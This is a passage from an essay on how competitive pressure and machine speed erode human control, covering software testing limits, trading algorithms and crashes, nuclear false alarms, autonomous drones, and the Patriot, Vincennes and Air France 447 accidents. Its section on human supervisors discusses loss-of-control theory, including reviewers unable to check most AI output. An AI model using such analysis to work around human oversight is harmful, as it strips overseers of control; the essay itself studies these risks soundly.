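These documents are good evidence that officials in a race can come to see testing as an obstacle. It is too early to tell whether weapons will fail more often as a result, and nobody has yet linked a particular failure to the cuts. Faster testing also does not have to be worse. GAO itself recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test in repeated cycles, which might let them work faster. The department agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five, but according to the August letter it had not addressed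 any of them, though it had already cut its testers.

### Other grounds for confidence

One reply from engineers who accept the statistics is to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. A proof can cover every permitted input, including combinations that would take centuries to test. Littlewood and Strigini objected that proofs can contain mistakes, and so can the formal descriptions of the system and its surroundings that they rely on. A perfect proof that MCAS followed its specification would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because the specification was dangerous.

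The tools for proof have improved since then, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Complexity also limits formal proof. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. A company rushing to add functions to an old design will find that difficult.

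Another approach is redundancy. Three teams can write separate versions of a program, and the system can follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system running once per second would then have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are not independent, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred.

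Experiments do not support the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Using several versions still makes a system more reliable than using one, but engineers cannot calculate the chance of a shared failure by multiplying each version's probability of failure.

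It is often easier to require less reliability from complicated software. If a separate, simple safety device can shut down a reactor when the main controls fail, the main controls don't have to be nearly perfect. In the early 1990s, British guidelines for nuclear power did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can support a failure rate of one in 10,000 by running about 30,000 demands without a failure. They can also simulate demands quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula implies that testers could expect to see even a one-in-a-billion failure within about 1.3 years. Simulation doesn't help as much with a flight control system, which has to handle at least ten inputs per second. Faster computers have made such tests easier to run,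 but Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that the tests' value then depends on whether the simulation is realistic and can detect wrong answers.

Companies can also release a product in stages, adding customers as the hours without a failure accumulate. This limits the harm from common faults and produces evidence from real use, but it makes the early customers part of the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who knows nothing else about a system, and has seen it run for t hours without a failure, should expect only a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without one. A company without other evidence therefore takes a considerable risk each time it doubles the total hours of use. That risk may be acceptable for a photo app, where a failure does little harm, but not for a product whose first failure could kill hundreds of people. A competitor's progress also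 gives the company a reason to shorten each stage.

Monitoring in service can provide far more evidence than any test. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, and operators could confirm this because they had so many switches. Even so, the network had a large outage on 15 January 1990. Monitoring works best when failures are small and makers can correct the faults before they cause serious harm. It also depends on somebody recording the data. Pilots have tended not to report the F-35's resets, and the Americans at Dhahran left their Patriot recorders off. Israeli recordings did reveal the Patriot's fault in time, but the crew at Dhahran received neither the corrected software nor a clear instruction to restart the computer.

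## How speed and interaction between rivals take decisions away from people

Monitoring a system in use helps only if people have time to act on what they learn, and competition can reduce that time. When a rival's machine responds faster than a person can, each human check adds a delay that the rival does not face, so competitors will be tempted to remove the check. The outcome then depends on how the two systems interact, which nobody has tested because rivals do not share their software.

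In a harmless example from 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, perhaps because its owner had no copy and planned to buy one if an order came in. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each time both programs had updated, roughly once a day. The higher price reached $23,698,655.93 before anyone stepped in.

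At that rate, a price takes about ten days to grow tenfold, so the sellers had weeks to notice. If the programs had updated ten times a second, the same increase would have taken about one second. A person needs about 0.2 seconds to react to a light, and far longer to work out why a number on a screen is wrong.

### Trading in millionths of a second

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Suppose one of them offers to sell a share at £10.00, and news then makes the share worth £10.01. The firm tries to cancel its offer while its rivals try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a rival whose order arrives before the cancellation gains a penny at the firm's expense. Economists call this latency arbitrage. A firm that asked a person to approve each order would lose the race every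 time.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including the failed attempts that ordinary trading data leave out. The sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and a person takes at least 20,000 times as long to react.

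A tick is the smallest step by which a price can move, and the average race was worth only about half a tick. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

Firms spend heavily to stay in these races. One example in Romero's *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (2015) is a private project from 2010, a $300 million cable that cut about three thousandths of a second from the round trip between Chicago and the New York area. Such spending does not eliminate the profits. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim found that a typical chance to exploit a price difference between Chicago and New York lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, while the profit from each chance hardly changed. The slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*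 describe these profits as seemingly constant.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that firms compete on speed because exchanges handle orders one by one. They propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them at once in an auction. Being a millionth of a second faster would then rarely help, and firms would compete on price instead. In a letter to the CFTC, the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues add that such auctions would probably make markets less prone to small sudden crashes, since continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast.

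Traders use machines this fast because the rules reward speed, so an exchange could end the race without anyone giving up computers. The auctions would remove a wasteful contest, but they would still leave each trade to machines, because a tenth of a second is too short for a person to decide anything.

The only visible harm from most of these races is that trading becomes slightly more expensive. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that eliminate the races would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. The danger comes when many fast programs react to the same shock.

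### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the futures regulator (CFTC) and the stock market regulator (SEC). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

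Prices were already unusually unsteady that day. At 2.32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they do not like to hold many contracts for long, so they soon began passing the same ones back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the joint report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

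The selling program could not distinguish this activity from real demand. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a 9 per cent rule sets a target of 1,800 sales for the next. If fast traders then push the volume to 100,000 by swapping contracts among themselves, the target rises to 9,000, although nobody wants to own more contracts. Like the booksellers' programs, each side's program followed a rule that worked well enough in an ordinary market.

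By 2.45 pm, the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. Waiting buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price steadied when trading resumed, and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. Some shares and funds kept falling, and investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

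Researchers and officials have argued about the cause since. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. When these traders detect that a price is about to move, they rush to buy or sell the last contracts available at the old price. In a calm market, this speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds. On 6 May, it repeatedly used up the last buy orders at each price amid heavy selling. The official report agrees with this analysis but is not fully independent of it, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the same paper.

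In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the next year. But he had switched off his main program by about 2.40 pm, before the steepest fall, so he may have helped to weaken the market but is very unlikely to have caused the collapse alone.

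Competition explains only part of the crash, since the mutual fund company was not racing anyone. It had previously taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand, but on 6 May its program took about 20 minutes. The race for speed affected what happened next, because firms that had invested in being faster than their rivals all tried to get out before the others.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

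Two years later, on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost control of its own trading. The firm, which handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed American shares, made more than 4 million trades by mistake and lost over $460 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how this happened.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code to let its customers take part. The code went into a router, a program that divides a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. To switch the new function on, programmers reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, programmers had moved the counter it used to detect when an order was complete, and they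 had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

A technician then copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed one. On that server, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should. It turned 212 customer orders into millions, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had 45 minutes, far longer than they needed to disconnect the router, but they spent the time looking for the cause while it kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those run Power Peg too. The company had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits traders were supposed to stay within, and lagged when trading was heavy. An automated system had sent 97 emails mentioning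 Power Peg before the market opened, but staff did not usually read such messages.

Knight's system traded so fast that each minute of the fault lost a lot of money, and it was so hard to understand that staff needed many minutes to work out what was wrong. The role of competition is less clear. Knight had only four weeks between the regulator's approval of the exchange's programme on 3 July and the launch, and a broker that missed the launch might have lost orders to others. But the SEC does not blame haste, and some of the precautions it found missing were cheap, such as having a second technician check the servers, which could have prevented the whole event.

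### Trading halts and risk checks

Since 2011, a rule meant to prevent such losses has required American brokers to use automatic checks that block mistaken orders and orders above a set limit. Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that it complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. It paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

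Such checks can also work only in part. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. The checks prevented a far greater loss, but the trader had been able to dismiss a warning without reading all of it.

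Exchanges also introduced new halts after the 2010 crash. Since 2013, they have rejected trades at prices too far from a share's average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A separate rule stops the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day. It halted trading four times in March 2020, as investors panicked about COVID-19, and each time trading resumed without a crash like that of 2010. Nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

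On 24 August 2015, the halts for single shares helped less. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds hold a basket of shares, and traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. When the halts interrupted this trading, some funds sold for much less than the shares they held were worth.

In January 2016, China's regulators introduced a rule that paused the stock market after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The safeguard was badly set and gave investors a new reason to race, because those who feared being shut in rushed to sell before the market reached the limit. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulators then suspended it.

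Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an organised reopening, because a pause stops everyone from trying to trade ahead of everyone else. This is the main strength of a halt, since a firm that stops alone may lose money to those that continue, but no firm is put at a disadvantage when the exchange stops all trading. The five-second pause of 2010 also did not depend on a person deciding in time, because software applied a rule that people had set in advance.

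### Minutes to judge a nuclear warning

Nuclear forces have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can pause trading, and for decades their commanders have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps 15 or less. If detecting and checking an attack takes 8 minutes and carrying out an order to retaliate takes 10, a 30-minute flight leaves 12 minutes for the decision. A 15-minute flight leaves none, unless the country is willing to wait until the missiles have landed. Each side therefore reduced the other's time to decide by building faster missiles or placing them closer.

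On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other command posts showed a large Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. A training scenario had entered the live warning system. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain of the danger. The Americans built a separate centre for tests, but the following June a faulty 46-cent chip caused the screens to show a missile attack again.

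The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system showed one American missile launch, then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody can say how close the world came to war.

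These incidents support the claim that complicated warning systems fail in ways their designers do not foresee. They are weaker evidence that people lose control of such systems, since people caught the errors each time. Petrov and the American officers had some minutes to catch them and could compare the warning with other sensors. Breaking Defense reported Danzig's warning that a person whose information all comes from one machine is not an independent check on it.

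A rival can remove that second source. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, describes a war in Europe in which American defences shoot down Russia's non-nuclear missiles. Russia might attack American early-warning satellites to weaken those defences. The same satellites also detect nuclear launches, so the United States could mistake an attack with a much more limited aim for the start of a nuclear strike.

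Automation can also give people more time to decide. From the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which could allow a small crew in a bunker to order retaliation if nuclear explosions had destroyed the leadership. One of its developers, Valery Yarynich, argued that it made a hasty decision less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliating later did not have to act on a doubtful warning. His argument depends on the system working correctly and the leaders trusting it.

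### Drones that lose contact with their operators

In Ukraine, both armies jam each other's drones by drowning out their radio signals with stronger ones, which leaves the operators with less time and information. A small attack drone normally sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio. The signal often weakens near the target, where the drone flies low and the jammers are close. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's drones of this kind failed to reach their targets, with jamming one of several causes.

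One remedy is to let the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A gain that large gives both sides a very strong reason to use such software.

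The person still chooses the target in this arrangement. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and a pilot without a link cannot call it off during that time if a civilian appears.

Russia may have gone further. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own, using a commercial computer module to analyse images. The service had examined captured drones, but Ukraine is a party to the war, and the equipment alone does not prove that the drone selects targets reliably.

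This change happened mainly because the enemy cut the connection, not because of speed. Without a connection, the person could not take part, however slow the battle was. To get around jamming, both sides also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, often more than ten kilometres long, through which the pilot keeps control. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but armies adopted it because it worked, and it kept people in control under intense competition.

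### The mobilisation plans of 1914

Danzig uses the example of mobilisation in 1914 to argue more broadly that leaders lost control of an entire war to plans built for speed. Gavin's *Crisis Instability and Preemption* sets out this argument, then explains why historians have challenged it.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to defeat France first and then send its troops east by rail, which would work only if it mobilised faster than both. Whoever mobilised first would gain an advantage, so waiting was dangerous, and a country whose neighbour had mobilised risked defeat unless it did the same. Once hundreds of thousands of soldiers were on trains, their commanders could not easily redirect them. Germany also had a reason to fight sooner, because France and Russia intended to build more railways, which would shrink its lead.

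Russian generals faced a similar problem. In July 1914, their government considered mobilising only against Austria, to pressure it without provoking Germany. According to The New York Review of Books, this horrified General Sergei Dobrorolski, who ran the general staff's mobilisation section, because the army had planned to mobilise against both countries at once.

But leaders could still interrupt the plans. On 29 July, Tsar Nicholas II cancelled an order for general mobilisation after a telegram from the Kaiser, and gave the order again the next day when his ministers and generals pressed him. On 1 August, the Kaiser halted the advance into Luxembourg for several hours because he believed that Britain was offering to keep France out of the war. He let it continue when this turned out to be a misunderstanding. Both rulers had the power to stop, but neither had a smaller plan that his generals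 considered workable.

Gavin also points out that diplomacy kept several dangerous European crises between 1905 and 1913 from becoming a world war. The railways already existed then, so they cannot by themselves explain why 1914 was different. The Austrians debated for more than three weeks before sending Serbia their ultimatum, which does not suggest that events moved too fast for discussion. Gavin argues that political rivalries caused the war.

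Other historians believe that leaders ran the risk deliberately. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, argues that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, took a "calculated risk" by backing a local war against Serbia while accepting that a continental one might follow, partly because he feared Russia's growing power. Scholars discussing Marc Trachtenberg's work on the H-Diplo/ISSF forum make the related point that the danger of war put pressure on states to compromise, so a government might move towards war to get a better settlement. On this view, Bethmann Hollweg looks more like the leader in a model of racing, who knows the odds and gambles, than a man forced into war by a timetable.

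Leaders also misjudged the technology. Van Evera (1984) argues that machine guns, barbed wire and even railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, yet Europeans came to believe that attackers would win quickly. Their hurry to strike first came partly from this false belief, and better knowledge of their own weapons might have made them more patient.

I find the historians more convincing on the cause of the war, but a weaker version of Danzig's claim holds up.

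Gavin thinks that railways left governments less time to make good decisions, and that the institutions they used to consult allies and opponents had not adapted. He also notes that railways are easy to see, count and predict. Rivals in 1914 knew a good deal about one another's plans, whereas rivals who depend on secret software know much less.

### Whether machines could start a "flash war"

Paul Scharre and others have suggested that automated military systems could cause a "flash war", much as trading programs contributed to the sudden fall in stock prices in the 2010 flash crash. Systems on two sides would respond to each other's actions, and the fighting would start or spread before leaders could intervene. No such war has happened, so the argument that one could happen rests largely on the comparison with markets.

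The comparison is strongest on the danger of testing a system without its rival. Suppose side A's machines respond to every second hostile act with one of their own, while side B's respond to each act with three. One act by B then leads to an average of 0.5 by A, which lead to 1.5 by B, so the exchange grows by half in every round. After ten rounds, B is committing about 58 acts for each one at the start. If A had tested its system against a copy of itself, the result would have looked reassuring, because each round would have been only a quarter the size of the one before. A's restraint does not stop the escalation, just as the bookseller who always charged slightly less than his rival did not stop the price from rising.

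Competing automated systems can also cause a crisis that none of their owners wants. The firms trading on 6 May 2010 did not need to intend a market crash for their programs to produce one. In a wargame that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game is weak evidence, but unlike the market crash, it involved military decisions.

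In other ways, war is less prone to such a spiral. A trading program can act thousands of times a second, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover 10 kilometres. An army also eventually runs out of drones. Commanders can let machines track targets without letting them fire, whereas a trading program is useless unless it is allowed to trade. Scharre himself does not expect such fighting soon.

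Cyber operations fit the comparison better, because software can attack and respond without moving anything. Gavin warns that they may speed up a conflict and blind one or both sides to what is happening. They can also create pressure to strike early, because a cyberweapon becomes useless once the enemy fixes the software weakness it was designed to exploit, as Breaking Defense pointed out. But a state does not have to let a program choose how to retaliate, and the victim of a cyberattack can often repair the damage.

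The comparison fails most seriously because no outside authority can halt two armies. The Chicago exchange could halt every trader in the contract at once, and after the crash the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades at absurd prices, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Each government can limit its own machines in advance, for example by requiring a person's approval before a second shot. But a government that pauses alone while under attack may lose ships or aircraft, so it will be reluctant to set a strict limit unless it expects the other side to pause too. Rivals would have to arrange for both sides to pause, through hotlines or agreements made before the crisis.

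## Why a human supervisor may not be in control

Governments that set limits on their own machines usually promise to keep a person in charge. The person may be in the loop, so that the machine cannot act without approval, or on the loop, so that it acts unless the person objects. For about 20 years, American missile defences operated under a legal requirement for "positive human control". Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, complains that nobody ever defined this clearly, and that officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. (John Hawley is a US Army psychologist who worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years.)

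To control a machine, a person must at least see what matters, understand what it means, have time to respond, have a working way to intervene, and be willing to use it. If each of these five conditions holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only 59 per cent of the time. Improving one condition may also achieve nothing if another is missing. For example, a clearer display does not help a supervisor who needs ten seconds to respond but has only four.

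### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out a general limit on control, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a machine can go wrong in D different ways, its supervisor has R different responses, and no response leads to the same result for two different faults. If D is larger than R, the supervisor has to use some response for at least D/R faults, and each of those faults leads to a different result. With 12 faults and 3 responses, there will be at least four different results. If only one result is acceptable, the supervisor needs at least as many responses as there are faults, in this case 12.

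The law is less demanding when one response works for many faults. Switching off a lathe deals with nearly any fault, and a trading halt works in much the same way. But a pilot cannot switch off an aircraft in flight, and a missile crew that holds its fire may die if the attack is real. The power to approve or reject therefore equips a supervisor well only when rejecting is always safe.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition incorporates Ashby's law, so a controller needs requisite variety. It also needs the ability to change goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and subordinates whose goals do not conflict with the overall one. Variety includes the speed of responses as well as their number. For example, a defence that can shoot down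 any single missile may fail against 1,000 at once. People who review a machine's work, such as programmers checking code written by AI, face the same problem. If a machine makes 400 recommendations an hour and a reviewer needs three minutes for each, the reviewer can check only 20 of them, or 5 per cent.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A supervisor who expects to be punished for stopping a production line may never press the stop button, so in practice the system has one fewer response than it was designed to have.

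On this definition, people can lose control in degrees, and whether they have lost it depends on which person and which goal we consider. If a lorry driver steals the cargo, the driver still controls the lorry but the delivery company does not. A traveller stuck in traffic may lose control of the route but save the holiday by booking a later flight.

This definition helps to locate a failure, but it's so broad that a heating system too weak for a blizzard counts as a loss of control. Ashby's law explains why a supervisor might be overwhelmed, but it rarely predicts when, because nobody can list in advance all the disturbances that a real weapon or AI model will meet.

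### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of automation", a short essay about the operators of power stations, chemical plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest tasks. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

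Research on attention has shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. And if the machine was installed because it makes decisions faster or better than the operator, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens.

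Taking over is harder still because skills fade without practice. Suppose an operator used to handle 1,000 cases a year by hand, and a machine now handles all but the hardest one. The operator has to handle that case after a year without practice. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than before. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge described operators who came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant before taking control, but operators don't have time to do that in an emergency.

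The first people to supervise an automated plant have often run it by hand, but their successors lack that experience. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Her essay reported no new experiment, but later evidence supports parts of it. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study suggests that skill or attention can decline within months, but it was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of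 the fall.

A system can become safer overall as it is automated. Airliners, for example, have become much more automated since 1983 and also much safer. Bainbridge's argument is about the failures that remain and how much help to expect from the person on duty when one happens.

### Danzig on the human in the loop

Danzig went further in the CNAS report, judging that keeping people in the loop was "of little and declining benefit". Part of the reason, mentioned earlier from Breaking Defense, is that the person often knows only what the machine supplies. A missile crew, for example, sees only computers' interpretation of signals from radar and other sensors.

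Suppose a targeting system misidentifies 10 of every 1,000 objects. A supervisor who can look at each object through a window might catch nine of those errors and miss one. A supervisor who sees only a symbol marked "hostile" has little reason to disagree, and might catch one and miss nine, even though both have the same formal power to overrule the system.

A national leader can face the same problem. Breaking Defense describes a hypothetical case in which North Korea launches a cyberattack on the American power grid and a computer wrongly attributes it to Russia. The president could still decide whether to retaliate, but the decision would be about the wrong country.

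Danzig's argument is strong when all the evidence passes through one machine. But people also know things they did not learn from the machine, such as an airline's timetable or what a real attack would probably look like, and designers can give them a second, independent sensor. How much a person helps therefore depends partly on the design. Danzig's claim that this benefit is declining is a forecast, and the report's summary gives no measurements to support it. Approval is also needed for more than catching errors, since somebody has to decide whether a correctly identified target is worth attacking and answer for that decision.

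### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew must authorise each shot, or an automatic one, in which it fires unless the crew stops it. The logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. In automatic mode, its crew had few chances to influence a decision to fire.

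The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scuds arrived too quickly for the semi-automatic mode. Hawley writes that success made the Army complacent, and that it came to trust the automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. He warned about this in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was coming for them. They had about one minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had no independent information and almost no time to look for it. They also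 lacked the knowledge to doubt the computer. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but according to *Machine Failing*, nobody had corrected the fault or included it in the crews' training.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check each target again before firing. Ten days after the first accident, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant for them to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile at the predicted location. Its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

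Breaking Defense reports that the Army had taken the batteries off automatic mode and that the misunderstood order turned it back on, but in Hawley's more detailed account, the batteries had never left automatic mode. The officer had the authority and the means to hold fire, and apparently wanted to, but he did not know or did not remember what his order would make the system do. The standby rule was a safeguard, but it also made the system's mode easier to forget.

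The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to shoot. Luckily, no more missiles came. In Chin and colleagues' terms, senior commanders regained control over the goal of not shooting down friendly aircraft by giving up much of their control over the goal of stopping missiles.

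An enemy's fast missiles explain why the crews had so little time, but no rival made the Army shorten their training.

### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was investigating reports of Iranian attacks on merchant vessels, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. The ship's combat computer, Aegis, correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

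Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. In the middle of a fight, an operator who saw "11,000 feet" had to find or remember the earlier reading of, say, 9,000 and compare the two. In the 1970s, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for displaying the rate of change.

Some operators may also have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude. Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away, so anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about a descending plane. Navy investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to match.

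On each of these accounts, the crew failed to understand information that the ship already had. They decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, which left little time to correct a mistake. They did have a way to intervene, since they could have held their fire.

The Stanley Center, a policy organisation, groups the *Vincennes* with the Patriot accidents as cases of people trusting a machine too much. That description fits the Patriot crews better. Unless the track numbers were to blame, the *Vincennes* crew contradicted their computer and introduced the fatal error themselves.

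### USS *John S. McCain*

People can lose control of a machine even when it makes no decisions. On 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking a tanker near Singapore when its captain ordered one sailor to steer and another to control the propellers. While transferring the propeller controls to the second sailor's touch screen, the crew also transferred the steering without noticing. The first sailor announced that he could no longer steer. The crew then slowed one propeller but not the other, which helped to turn the ship into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

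The NTSB calls this a "perceived loss of steering", because the rudder still worked from the other station. The crew were willing to act and had about three minutes, but they did not understand their own ship well enough to know which station had control. According to the Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’*, investigators concluded that the crew could have avoided the collision as late as half a minute before.

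The captain had added to the confusion while trying to make the ship easier to control. According to *Machine Failing*, he did not understand some of the navigation system's automatic functions and had become used to running it in a backup mode. That mode removed built-in safeguards and let several stations take over the steering. The sailors on the bridge were also exhausted.

The NTSB put most of the blame on the Navy, whose poor oversight had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would bring back physical throttles, whose position shows everyone nearby the last command given to the engine.

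### Air France flight 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 comes closest to what Bainbridge described. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors for less than a minute. The autopilot switched itself off, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

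In their 2012 final report, French investigators concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and nobody mentioned it. The warning system then made the situation harder to understand. When the measured speed fell very low, the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

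The pilots had working controls and, at first, enough time and altitude to recover, but they could not make sense of what they saw and heard. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed readings, because the autopilot normally flew the plane there.

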